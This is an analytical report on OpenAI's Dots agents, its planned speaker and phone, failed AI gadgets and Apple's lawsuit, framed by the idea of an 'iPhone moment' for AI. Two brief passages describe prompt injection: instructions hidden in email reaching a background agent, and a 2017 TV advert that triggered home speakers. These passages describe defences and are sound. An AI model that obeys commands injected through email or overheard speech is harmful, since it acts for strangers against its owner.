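The reply is weaker for delegation at work. An employee can paste a paragraph into ChatGPT without asking, but they usually need permission to connect an agent to the company's mailbox or customer records. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* finds that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task at work as outside it. Demand for delegation is therefore greatest at work, where employers have the most control over it.

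A better product could still make employers more willing to give permission, for instance by recording what an agent did and limiting what it can access. But unlike the first iPhone, it would have to persuade a security department as well as its user. Personal errands are a fairer test of Altman's explanation. If a reliable agent for booking dinners and sorting private email spread quickly, he would be right that people had been waiting for a product. If people tried it, agreed that it worked and went back to doing these tasks themselves, habit would be the better explanation.

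## How OpenAI's software plans fit the comparison

Dots, OpenAI's agents for the kind of errand Altman still does by hand, are the company's most direct attempt so far at the product he said was missing. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026, about five weeks after his interview came out, for individual customers paying at least $100 a month for ChatGPT. It extended them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December.

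### What OpenAI opened, closed and merged

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, an assistant with its own virtual computer |
| October 2025 | Other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, and Atlas, a web browser built around ChatGPT |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks |
| September 2026 | Dots, an office suite and a new kind of app inside ChatGPT |
| December 2026 | Dots for $20 subscribers |

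The idea behind Dots predates the name. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* described an assistant that could use websites, create spreadsheets and ask permission before "actions of consequence". The October 2025 apps let people use other companies' services within the chat, for instance to look through homes on Zillow. ChatGPT Work gathers material from a user's apps and files and turns it into documents and presentations, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026).

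OpenAI also dropped products. It released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, in the autumn of 2025 and later abandoned it. Altman explained why to the YouTube interviewer Ti Morse in July 2026. According to 凤凰网's translation, he said he had nothing against Sora, but coding agents mattered more and needed the computing power and the people. He compared the decision to dropping robotics when work on GPT-3 began. OpenAI has dropped Atlas too, although ChatGPT's desktop app now includes a browser.

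OpenAI combined what remained, merging the separate ChatGPT and Codex apps into one called ChatGPT, as TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* explains. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's core products, told the Financial Times that the goal was a personal agent capable of "helping you across everything in your life", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. After the merger, people no longer had to choose between two OpenAI apps, but they still faced the choice Altman described to Senra, between doing a job themselves on the computer and handing it to an agent.

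### How a Dot works

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that the owner bought a few weeks ago and that now costs $300 less. With the likely details filled in, the job runs as follows:

1. The owner creates a Dot in ChatGPT. It has its own computer and browser in the cloud, and it starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the owner.
2. The owner lets it read the mailbox that contains the receipt.
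3. While the owner does something else, the Dot reads the mailbox, finds the receipt and notices the lower price.
4. It looks up the shop's price-match policy on the web.
5. It tells the owner about the refund and asks whether to claim it.
6. If the owner approves, it starts the refund request.

The owner never typed a request for any of this. A Dot can also take text or voice instructions like any other agent, and people can message it from ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams.

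A new Dot can use very little beyond its own computer. In *OpenAI's Dots*, a hands-on review for the Apple site MacStories, Voorhees found that his Dot requested more access whenever a task needed it, and that the requests felt natural instead of annoying. A Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that a Dot looks for ways to help "in the background" using tools that can read the connected apps but not change them. This restriction limits the harm that instructions hidden in an email could do during that background work.

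Dots follow stricter rules when they act. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that owners can write their own rules about what a Dot may do alone, and that a separate check runs before it acts. In the United States, a Dot can buy things through a feature called Wallet once the owner approves the purchase. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes Wallet and two other features added in December. Dots can now sign in to websites with a password manager, and owners can monitor, stop or redirect background work from a new screen. This screen is close to the pause button that a participant in Shome and colleagues' study wanted.

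In the television example, the Dot saves the owner from having to notice the price, search for the policy and fill in the form, but the owner still makes the decision. The accounts, the shop's website and the phone that shows the question stay the same, so a Dot is a new way to use existing services and replaces few of them.

### What reviewers found

The most useful early test of Dots is in Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026), which covers everything OpenAI announced on the day it launched them. Shipper used one for several days beforehand. It filtered his email and Slack messages so that he could deal with them without opening his inbox, which is almost exactly what Altman told Senra he could not bring himself to do. When he was rescheduling a flight, it warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request he had not yet read.

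Shipper still thought the product too buggy to recommend. It dropped messages, had trouble with permissions and often failed to connect to ChatGPT's browser. He and his Dot both got confused about whether it should work on its own computer, in the browser beside his main chat, or in a separate chat it had started. For him, Dots worsened the confusion that Altman had called a product failure, because they added more places where work could happen. Yet he kept turning to his Dot before he thought of starting a Codex task.

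Voorhees also used his Dot more and more, despite its limits. Each person could have only one, so his work and private errands shared one long conversation, which ChatGPT's search did not cover. The Dot could use only one Mac at a time, and only while the ChatGPT app was open on it. The agents also had trouble during a live public demonstration, which The American Bazaar covered in *OpenAI's new AI agent has a 'slow morning'* (2026).

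Two months later, Ortiz was more enthusiastic. She had been a sceptic who rarely found a good use for an agent, but a Dot she set up on a whim began sending her observations that "honestly amazed" her, without any instructions. Her experience suggests that an assistant that acts unasked can help people who don't know what to ask for. Karo (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Might Be the Biggest Deal for AI Beginners*, also thinks Dots make agents easy for newcomers, but objects that they hide their reasoning, which makes it harder to learn from them.

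These are technology writers who try new products for a living, and most of them tested Dots within days of the launch. OpenAI does not appear to have said how many people use Dots, how often Dots finish a job, or how many owners stop using them.

The closest thing to a success rate is a test of the models behind them. OpenAI's *LifeVal* introduces a benchmark of everyday tasks such as finding childcare and filling in government forms. A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), gives the scores on its 169 tasks:

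| Model | Released | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, which ran Dots at launch | September 2026 | 80.6% |

The score averages the marks from several attempts at each task, so it may differ from the share of errands that a model completes. OpenAI has not published the full list of tasks or how it marks them, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. If the figures are roughly right, Dots started with a model that lost about a fifth of the available marks on ordinary errands, which is a good reason for it to ask before claiming a refund.

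### One interface and one API

Altman wants people to use OpenAI's models through one interface, and other companies to build on them through one API, which lets their software send requests to the models. Dots are part of the interface. For companies building on the models, OpenAI's *Laidiena piezīmes* (2026), the Latvian edition of its release notes, records the public test in September of an Agents API, which lets companies build their own agents on the system that runs Codex.

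OpenAI's position differs from Apple's when it opened the App Store.

| | Apple in 2008 | OpenAI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Its own phone | Other companies' phones and computers, plus a cloud computer for each Dot |
| Operating system | Its own | Other companies' |
| Outside software | Apps from one store, each approved by Apple | Apps inside ChatGPT, connections to outside apps, and separate products built on the API |

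Apple could change the phone whenever a product idea required it, while OpenAI has to ask other companies for changes or find a workaround. One workaround is to give each Dot a computer in the cloud, so that it can keep working after its owner closes the laptop. The Dot still needs other companies' permission or tolerance to read a mailbox or use a shop's website. OpenAI's planned speaker and phone would give the company its own devices but would not remove that dependence.

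OpenAI can fix some of this by making more of the software itself. Shipper noticed that when a Dot edits a Google document through its browser, the changes "practically crawl in", because Google did not design Google Docs for agents. OpenAI intends its new office suite to replace Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. The suite doesn't have this delay, and a Dot can do anything in it that its owner can. Apple made the iPhone and its operating system together for much the same reason.

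This is hard to reconcile with Altman's wish not to compete with his customers. He told Morse that he had no interest in building every specialised product or startup that could run on OpenAI's models, and that he hoped the company would simply be very good at producing intelligence. In the same conversation, he admired a startup, about two weeks old, that had rebuilt a set of office programs for both people and AI to use. Two months later, OpenAI released its own set of office programs. OpenAI also sells Presence, a service that sets up agents for jobs such as resolving billing problems. Many startups offer the same kind of service.

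His promise not to build everything still allows OpenAI to build the products that most people use. The iPhone's history also suggests that a platform can succeed while competing with its partners. Google's maps helped sell the first iPhone, and Apple replaced them with its own in 2012. Competing with partners could still hurt OpenAI, though. Dots are useful only if other companies let them in, and a company that expects OpenAI to copy its product has less reason to do so.

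OpenAI is less restrictive than Apple in one respect. Shipper reports that people can use the allowance included in their ChatGPT subscription inside other companies' apps, starting with about 15 partners. A partner could then design a better interface than ChatGPT's and let customers use the model through their own subscriptions. If AI's iPhone moment needs many attempts at a product idea, this arrangement makes it more likely to happen, but also raises the chance that the product will come from another company.

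### Whether better models will produce the interface

Altman called the missing interface a product failure, but his stated priorities are mostly research and computing power. He told Senra that if OpenAI built intelligent enough models and got them to enough people, the rest should follow. When Morse asked about the biggest obstacles, he named chips and then electricity. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, makes the business case for the same order of priorities in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026): "One investment in model research supports many products."

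Dots provide some evidence for this view. GPT-5.2 scored 49% on errands, too low for any designer to make a good errand-runner from it, and the jump to 80% came from research. A month before the December expansion, Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, said that bringing Dots to a mass public would also take a breakthrough in efficiency. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI now says it has made one. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol handles harder everyday tasks for about a seventh of what GPT-6 Astra costs, and OpenAI sends simpler jobs to cheaper models.

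The cheapest subscription that includes Dots fell from $100 to $20 a month in nine weeks. Apple took just over a year to cut the iPhone's starting price from $499 to $199. This comparison makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should, because a subscription price doesn't have to cover the cost of running a Dot. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year.

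Better models can also improve the interface. Ortiz found that a Dot needs less instruction when it infers what its owner cares about. Models now also write much of the software, so OpenAI can try product ideas faster. Shipper counted more than 20 launches on the day Dots appeared, far more than at any of the company's earlier developer conferences.

The same evidence also supports a good case against Altman's view. GPT-5.6 already scored 80% on LifeVal in July, so by that measure a model capable of running Dots existed almost twelve weeks before Dots did. OpenAI was also behind its competitors. Shipper says Dots will look familiar to anyone who has used Meta's Muse, Elon Musk's Grok Bots or smaller rivals. If good models led to good interfaces, OpenAI, which has one of the best models, should not have needed to catch up with other companies' interfaces.

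Many of the faults that reviewers found have little to do with the model's intelligence. A smarter model would not add search to a conversation or let the owner connect two Macs. It might choose better between its own computer and the owner's browser, but a clearer design would offer fewer places to work. Shipper worries that OpenAI is adding too much at once and could lose the simplicity that made Codex good. Apple, by contrast, stopped all other work on the iPhone's software until its engineers had made a usable keyboard.

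OpenAI's research may also run ahead of what the company is willing to release, and its products can't benefit from a model it withholds. OpenAI launched Dots on GPT-6 Astra less than a day after delaying that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*.

Research seems to have determined when Dots became possible and how many people could afford them, while the confusion over where a Dot works is a failure of design. Altman's two statements are compatible if he means that models come first and design still has to be done, but not if "the rest should follow" means that design will happen without effort. OpenAI's decision to drop Sora and spend the resources on agents suggests that even Altman does not believe design will happen that way.

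### What Altman said in October

Altman returned to the subject on *Cheeky Pint*, the podcast of John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The episode, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, appeared on 29 October 2026, a month after Dots. According to its summary, Altman explains why businesses must adapt as "personal agents replace traditional web forms and mobile apps" (Cheeky Pint, 2026). That wording is the podcast's, and none of the episode's chapter titles mentions forms or apps, so Altman may not have used those exact words.

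The idea could also change how businesses deal with their customers. A web form exists because a business needs information in a fixed order and a person has to type it in. An agent that already knows the address and delivery date could send them straight to the business's software. The business would no longer need the form, but it would lose the page where it shows customers its brand and other offers. Some businesses will therefore resist, and OpenAI cannot force them to cooperate through interface design.

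Altman also told Collison about children of eight or ten who describe a video game and have a working one in about ten minutes. He said they expect this of technology, and that if they want something useful, "the computer's supposed to make it". If so, people might have small programs made as they need them instead of waiting for a company to find the right product. The example also fits the idea that people without old routines change first.

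His emphasis seems to have changed more than his substantive view. In 2025, he imagined an interface that "almost melts away", and in July 2026 he told Morse that persistent agents would be the third stage of AI products, after chatbots and coding agents. In August, he said companies like his own were responsible for making a product that feels natural. By October, at least in the podcast's summary, he placed part of the responsibility on businesses that still expect a human visitor. He had also launched Dots in the meantime, and OpenAI would sell more agents if they replaced forms.

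### Dots as a candidate for the iPhone moment

Dots would have to completely change how people use AI to count as its iPhone moment. They move in that direction, since a Dot can notify its owner of a refund without being asked, which neither search engines nor chatbots did. Shipper nearly meets a looser standard, under which it is enough to change how "someone" interfaces with technology. He handles his messages without opening his inbox and made his Dot the main way he uses ChatGPT.

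"Completely" is the harder part. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* advertises Dots as "built to handle everything", but the launch version could not reliably deliver messages. A Dot's owner still approves purchases, moves some projects into Codex by hand and uses most other programs in the old way. Removing the approvals would not help at present, because the models are not reliable enough to act alone.

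Based on the evidence from early December 2026, Dots do not meet the definition. It is too soon to rule out that they will, because most people with access have had it for only a few days. The iPhone also took years to reach a mass public, so a modest start would prove little. A better sign will be whether subscribers who try a Dot this winter still let it handle their email in the spring, and whether they have stopped checking the inbox themselves.

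## How OpenAI's planned devices fit the comparison

Dots run on other companies' phones and computers, so OpenAI can change only as much of the interface as those companies allow. OpenAI is also designing its own devices. Press reports describe two, a home speaker and a phone, but as of early December 2026 OpenAI does not appear to have shown either in public.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying the hardware company io for about $6.5 billion. The co-founders of io included Jony Ive, who led design at Apple when it made the iPhone, and Tang Tan, who had run product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. Tan became OpenAI's chief hardware officer, according to Apple's (2026) complaint against the company. Ive kept his design firm, LoveFrom, which works on OpenAI's planned devices.

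OpenAI had its first prototypes by November 2025, when Altman and Ive discussed the project on stage at an event held by Emerson Collective, an investment and philanthropy company. Altman repeated his Times Square comparison. He said the new device should feel as calm as sitting in a cabin by a lake, because the assistant would have learned enough about the user to choose good moments to interrupt. Ive expected the device to arrive in less than two years.

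In January 2026, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public affairs, said at Davos that the company was on track to unveil its first device in the latter part of the year. A month later, Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice-president, told a federal court that the device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027. OpenAI could still unveil the device in 2026 and sell it later, as Apple did when it showed the iPhone about six months before selling it.

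Welinder was responding to a trademark suit from iyO, a startup that objected that io's name was too similar to its own. In April, the court barred OpenAI from using the name "io" for hardware while the case continues (MacTech, 2026).

| Date | What became known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI is buying io | OpenAI's announcement |
| November 2025 | First prototypes exist | Altman and Ive on stage |
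| January 2026 | Unveiling planned for late 2026 | OpenAI executive |
| February 2026 | No deliveries before the end of February 2027 | OpenAI court filing |
| July and August 2026 | First device is a speaker costing over $300 | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| October 2026 | OpenAI is developing a "family of devices" | OpenAI court filing |
| November 2026 | A Foxconn subsidiary will help assemble a phone | Chinese press, citing suppliers |

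OpenAI has until the end of December to meet Lehane's schedule. As late as 26 November, Edwards (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device* that it was not obvious what an OpenAI device would look like or do.

### The speaker

Almost everything publicly known about the speaker comes from Bloomberg, whose reports other outlets have summarised. The device has no screen and runs on a battery. It has a camera and parts that move on their own, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) adds the shape and the price. Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* compares its size to a puck. A hockey puck is three inches across, so an owner could easily carry a device that size from the kitchen to a desk.

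The speaker is meant to be a physical version of ChatGPT in the home. Horne (2026) reports in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* that it may use its sensors and the owner's personal data to offer help without being asked. Nobody outside the project has described using one, but the reported features suggest how it might handle the dinner for six friends.

While cooking, the owner says it would be nice to see everyone next week. The speaker sends the sound to a model in OpenAI's data centres, and the model checks the owner's calendar and suggests Thursday. The owner agrees, holds a restaurant's menu up to the camera and asks whether it would suit a vegetarian. An agent such as a Dot then writes to the friends and books the table. On Wednesday the speaker might turn towards the owner and mention that one guest has cancelled. But the owner would still need a phone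 to compare three restaurants side by side or read the invitation before it goes out.

Keeping such a device calm would be difficult because, unlike a phone app that waits for a tap, it would have to determine when to speak. If it picked up 1,000 remarks a day in a busy household and wrongly responded to 1% of them, it would interrupt needlessly ten times a day. Cutting that to one needless interruption a day would mean wrongly responding to only one remark in 1,000, while still catching the few that deserve a response.

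In *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater*, Wallace (2026) thinks OpenAI's device looks like a rival to Amazon's voice assistant, not to the iPhone. Talking speakers date back to November 2014, when Amazon launched Alexa on the Echo. Amazon said in January 2019 that companies had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa built in. Apple took nearly four years to sell its first 100 million iPhones, so by that measure Alexa spread almost as fast. But people mostly used Alexa for music, timers and simple questions, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

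The old Alexa is an imperfect guide to OpenAI's planned speaker, because it matched requests to a fixed list of skills and could not hold a real conversation. Language models have removed that limit, but Amazon has used them in Alexa since 2025, so OpenAI's speaker would need some other advantage over an Echo. Three reported features could provide one: it can move, start conversations and use the information ChatGPT already has about its owner. The last is probably the hardest for Amazon to copy.

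### The phone

The evidence for the phone is weaker. *OpenAI's Reported AI Phone* (Ofonagoro, 2026) cites a 19 November report in China's Securities Times that FIH Mobile, a subsidiary of the iPhone assembler Foxconn, had won an order to help assemble it. The Securities Times cited supply-chain sources. A separate report from China's Cailian Press gave a release date of late 2027 or 2028. OpenAI has not confirmed the phone, and an order for its assembly would not guarantee that it goes on sale.

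The phone would reportedly be built around agents that carry out tasks across different services. Someone arranging the dinner on an ordinary phone opens a messaging app, a calendar, a map and a booking site, and carries information from one to the next. On the reported phone, the owner would state the goal once and an agent would move the information between services. The owner would still use a screen to compare restaurants and approve the booking.

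A phone would be a change of plan for OpenAI. According to the Wall Street Journal, Altman told staff in May 2025 that the company's first device would not be a phone, and that he wanted people to have it alongside their laptop and phone. The speaker still fits that plan, but the phone would replace one people already own and depend on.

New phone makers have usually struggled to persuade people to switch. Amazon released the Fire Phone in July 2014 with its own version of Android and an app store that lacked many popular programs. Within about two months it cut the contract price from $199 to 99 cents, and it later wrote off $170 million, mostly for unsold phones and commitments to suppliers. An agent that could use services without their apps would make a limited app store less of a disadvantage, but a bank or a messaging company could still refuse to give the agent access.

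### Context that an iPhone app cannot get

Tony Fadell, who led the creation of the iPod and worked on the first iPhone, told Edwards in November 2026 that OpenAI must build devices because it "cannot get contextual information out of the phone". Apple's products already collect much of the information an assistant would need about its user, but Apple's privacy rules prevent outside companies from accessing it. OpenAI therefore has to supply its own microphones, cameras and location sensors.

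Fadell's second reason is that OpenAI will want to run simple tasks on the device instead of in its data centres, and Apple may not allow that on the scale OpenAI wants. He expects a companion device, "a stripped-out smartphone without a screen", that sends what it senses through the owner's phone to agents elsewhere. He does not work for OpenAI and was speculating about its plans, but his explanation fits Altman's complaint in May 2026 that existing devices work only while someone is using them.

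Fadell overstates what Apple withholds. An iPhone app can use the microphone and location with the owner's permission, but it cannot keep the camera running in the background or read messages in other apps. The table compares what an assistant could learn in three places. The last column is partly guesswork because OpenAI has published nothing about a phone.

| Context | ChatGPT on an iPhone | Speaker at home | OpenAI's own phone |
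|---|---|---|---|
| Location | With permission | Only that the owner is home | Yes |
| Nearby conversation | After the owner starts a session, with a warning light on screen | In one room, possibly all day | Possibly all day |
| View from a camera | Only while the app is open | In one room | When the phone is out of a pocket |
| Email and calendar | Through connected accounts | Through connected accounts | Through connected accounts |
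| Messages in other apps | Only if the service allows a connection | Only if the service allows a connection | Possibly, by reading the screen |

The only context the speaker would add is what people say and do in one room without first opening an app. This could help with cooking, childcare or remembering a promise, but it would not supply the context Altman told Senra he lacked, which was nearly all written text.

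Fadell's argument therefore supports building a phone more than building a speaker. Whoever controls a phone's operating system decides what an assistant may read and when it may run. OpenAI's relations with Apple make that control more attractive to OpenAI. Apple put ChatGPT into Siri in late 2024, but in January 2026 it chose Google's Gemini as its main AI partner, as Fortune (2026) reports. Apple, which competes with OpenAI and is suing it, thus controls OpenAI's most important route to iPhone owners.

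But OpenAI could try out much of its idea more cheaply, without making a phone, on Google's Android, which runs most of the world's phones. Android lets owners replace the default assistant, and the replacement can read what is on the screen when the owner calls it up. If Android users showed little interest, an assistant's lack of context would look like a weaker reason to build hardware.

### People who did not buy the device

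A device that senses all day also records people who never agreed to it. Dinner guests, for example, may not know that the doughnut-shaped device on the shelf has a camera. California, where OpenAI is based, and several other American states require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Processing speech on the device and discarding it immediately would reduce the risk, but a puck-sized computer has room for only a small battery and processor. Guests would also still have to trust that the device worked this way.

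Better-understood products have already led to privacy claims. Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million to settle US government claims that it had kept children's Alexa recordings too long, and Apple agreed in 2025 to pay $95 million to settle claims that Siri had recorded people by accident. Neither company admitted wrongdoing. Both assistants were designed to wait for a spoken wake word, whereas an assistant that decides when to speak has to monitor much more.

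A device that listens to everyone can also take instructions from strangers. In 2017, Burger King broadcast a television advert that ended with a question meant to trigger Google's home speakers, and some of them began reading out a description of its burger. That was harmless because the speakers could do little else. A speaker connected to an email account and a payment card would need to limit whose commands it follows, because a stranger could use speech for prompt injection.

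Moving parts might help with some of this. Guests would learn more from seeing a camera turn away or close than from a setting in an app, and a device that turned towards the person speaking would show whom it was listening to. Whether OpenAI intends the parts for this purpose is unknown.

### The Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit r1

Two startups tried to sell AI devices in 2024, and neither came close to replacing the phone. Humane, founded by two former Apple employees and backed by Altman, made the AI Pin, a small computer that people wore on their clothes. They spoke to it or read text that a laser projected onto their palm. It cost $699 plus $24 a month. The Rabbit r1, a $199 handheld with a small screen and a scroll wheel, was supposed to operate other companies' apps for its owner.

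Humane had hoped to ship about 100,000 pins in its first year. The Verge, which obtained internal sales data, reported in August 2024 that Humane had taken about 10,000 orders, and that since May customers had returned more pins than they had bought. Customers still had only about 7,000. In February 2025 HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in, and ten days later the pins stopped working.

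Rabbit sold far more of its r1, about 100,000 in the first months, probably because the device was cheap and needed no subscription. Low use was a bigger problem than sales. Fast Company reported in September 2024 that only about 5,000 people used an r1 daily, a figure Rabbit disputed. At launch the r1 could operate only four services, including Uber and Spotify, and reviewers found that it often failed even with those.

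Some of the causes have since gone, and others have nothing to do with models.

| Cause of failure | Device | Have better models removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answers | Both | Mostly; speech models now reply at conversational speed |
| Wrong answers | Both | Partly; vision is still unreliable |
| Few services it could operate | Rabbit | Partly; agents can use many more, but some websites block them |
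| Overheating and short battery life | Humane | No, though a speaker can stay on a charger |
| A display that was hard to read in daylight | Humane | No |
| A monthly fee for a second phone line | Humane | No, though a speaker can use home Wi-Fi |
| Little that a phone could not do | Both | No |

The last cause is the most serious for OpenAI. Soon after the r1's launch, journalists at Android Authority got its software running on an ordinary Android phone. Rabbit objected that a copied app lacked the services behind the real product, but customers could fairly ask why they needed a separate gadget. Better models make that question harder to answer because they are available on phones too, as OpenAI's current models already are through the ChatGPT app.

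Ive told Bloomberg in May 2025 that both were "very poor products" and that the field lacked new ways of thinking. This applies Altman's diagnosis to hardware, but the failures only partly support it. In 2024 the models were too slow and inaccurate for any designer to build a good AI Pin, much as no designer could have turned the Treo into an iPhone. But even with the models of late 2026, people would still need a reason to own a pin as well as a phone, and finding that reason is a product design problem.

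OpenAI's speaker avoids several of the mistakes Humane made with its pin. It would cost less than half as much, and nobody has to wear it. But because it stays at home, it can't help its owner in the street, which was the pin's main attraction. This makes the speaker a less risky product but also less likely to replace the phone. Companies that sell smart glasses have instead chosen a device that people wear and take with them.

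### Apple's lawsuit

Apple sued OpenAI, io, Tan and the engineer Chang Liu on 10 July 2026, accusing them of stealing trade secrets to speed up OpenAI's hardware. Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop when he left in January, used a login fault to reach its files, and downloaded dozens of them while working for OpenAI, including one on how Apple makes and tests its circuit boards. Apple also alleges that Tan asked job candidates to bring "actual parts" from Apple to interviews, and that OpenAI's side got a supplier to use a secret metal-finishing technique by leading it to believe that Apple had agreed.

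OpenAI replied on 3 August in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that it neither had nor wanted Apple's secrets. It published messages in which Liu's former colleagues asked him to help them find files after he had left. The published messages also show that Apple's lawyer mistook OpenAI's general counsel for a former Apple employee, which undermines Apple's claim that OpenAI had ignored a warning in February. The messages give an innocent reason for some of Liu's contact with Apple, but they do not explain every download that Apple describes.

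Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that California allows a company to hire hundreds of a rival's employees, but that using documents they took would be a problem. In June, another judge in the same federal district dismissed a similar suit against OpenAI by Elon Musk's company xAI, ruling that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). Apple's case looks stronger because Apple alleges specific downloads and a specific manufacturing technique.

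Apple offered not to seek an immediate court order if OpenAI met five demands. OpenAI agreed to stop any use of Apple's information, halt any disclosure and preserve evidence, 9to5Mac reports, but the companies could not agree on inspecting devices and searching OpenAI's systems. Apple therefore asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial. It also said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

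At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar the former employees from using Apple's secrets. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He’s ‘Likely’ to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports that he was less sure about inspecting every device that might hold them, which he called a "huge ask". Hours earlier, OpenAI had alleged that an employee who left Apple for OpenAI and then returned had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence of this.

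After the judge's remark, OpenAI volunteered not to use the disputed information while the case continues. It also agreed to collect forensic images (exact copies of the stored data) from 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. This is a step towards the inspections it had resisted in August. OpenAI did not admit to having the secrets by promising not to use them, although some headlines treated the promise as an admission.

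The latest reported ruling concerned evidence. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026), published on 28 October, says that OpenAI must hand over more details about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools. The court does not appear to have ruled yet on the injunction or on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case.

### What the case could do to the launch

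Apple has asked the court to make OpenAI stop possessing and using Apple's secrets, return Apple's property and pay damages. It has not asked for a ban on OpenAI's devices. If the speaker contains nothing of Apple's, an injunction would do little except take up engineers' time. If it depends on a secret Apple process, OpenAI would have to replace that process before it could make the device. Changing the metal finish, for example, might require new tooling and tests and perhaps a new supplier, which could easily take months.

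The closest precedent is Uber's dispute with Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. In May 2017 a judge in the same federal district ordered Uber to return Waymo's files and keep one engineer away from work on laser sensors, but let Uber's self-driving programme continue. The companies settled in February 2018, with Uber giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million. In a similar outcome, OpenAI would lose money and perhaps some key people's time, but the launch would go ahead.

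Suppliers may affect OpenAI's plans as much as the judge's ruling. Apple says that OpenAI has engaged Foxconn, Luxshare and Goertek, all of which also work for Apple. A supplier that earns far more from iPhones than it could from a new speaker has good reason to be cautious about using any technique that might belong to Apple. That caution could slow OpenAI down even if it wins in court. The phone is at greater risk than the speaker because Tan and Liu worked largely on the iPhone at Apple.

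### A speaker or a phone

The speaker is the more direct test of Altman's claim that AI has the pieces but lacks the product idea. Microphones, cameras, batteries and small motors are ordinary parts, and the model already exists, so a success would be due mostly to design. But the distinctive feature of the reported device is that it would speak up at the right moment, which requires a model to judge a household's conversation correctly almost every time. If the speaker annoys people, the cause could plausibly be its design or its model.

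Altman told Senra that people do not know when to use the computer themselves and when to use Codex. The phone fits this problem better than the speaker does. A speaker would add another place to ask for things without changing the existing ones. A phone could put the agent and the apps in one system, with a screen for checking the results, and its maker could redesign all of it together, as Apple did with the iPhone, which also replaced a device people already carried.

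The phone's main advantage, though, would be access. Designers can already sketch an agent that works across every app, and OpenAI could build a limited version for Android. But on an iPhone, OpenAI cannot let the agent see and operate everything the owner can. Apple got the cooperation it needed for the first iPhone by negotiating with Cingular. If OpenAI has to make a phone to get the access it wants, then AI was missing that access as well as a product idea.

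## Whether AI has already had its iPhone moment

Altman assumes that AI's iPhone moment lies ahead. In early 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a talk at Berkeley's business school that it had already created an "iPhone moment for artificial intelligence", according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Chief Suggests ChatGPT Marks an AI Inflection Point* (2023). ChatGPT's versatility impressed him. People used it to write code, write fiction or plan meals, and millions could see for themselves what the technology might do.

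At Nvidia's conference that March, Huang went further, calling AI a new computing platform and saying that its iPhone moment "has started" (BigDATAwire, 2023). He was therefore talking about the public's discovery of AI and a new foundation for software. Altman was talking about a complete change in how people use technology, so both could be right. Huang also had a commercial interest in saying so, because Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who builds on AI.

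### Three tests in one phrase

The phrase "iPhone moment" combines three tests that a product can pass years apart, although "moment" suggests a single date. *Mass adoption* means a large part of the public uses the product regularly. *Changed use* means people do familiar jobs in a new way and largely give up the old one. A product is a *platform* when other companies build things on it that its maker never planned and find their customers through it.

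ChatGPT has developed in a different order from the iPhone. The iPhone first changed how people used their phones, as its earliest buyers were pinching and swiping in 2007. It became a platform with the App Store a year later, and reaching a mass public took several more years and much lower prices.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The figures below are OpenAI's own counts of weekly users, as reported by WERSM, The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* and ITdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*.

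| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| Within a year of launch | 100 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
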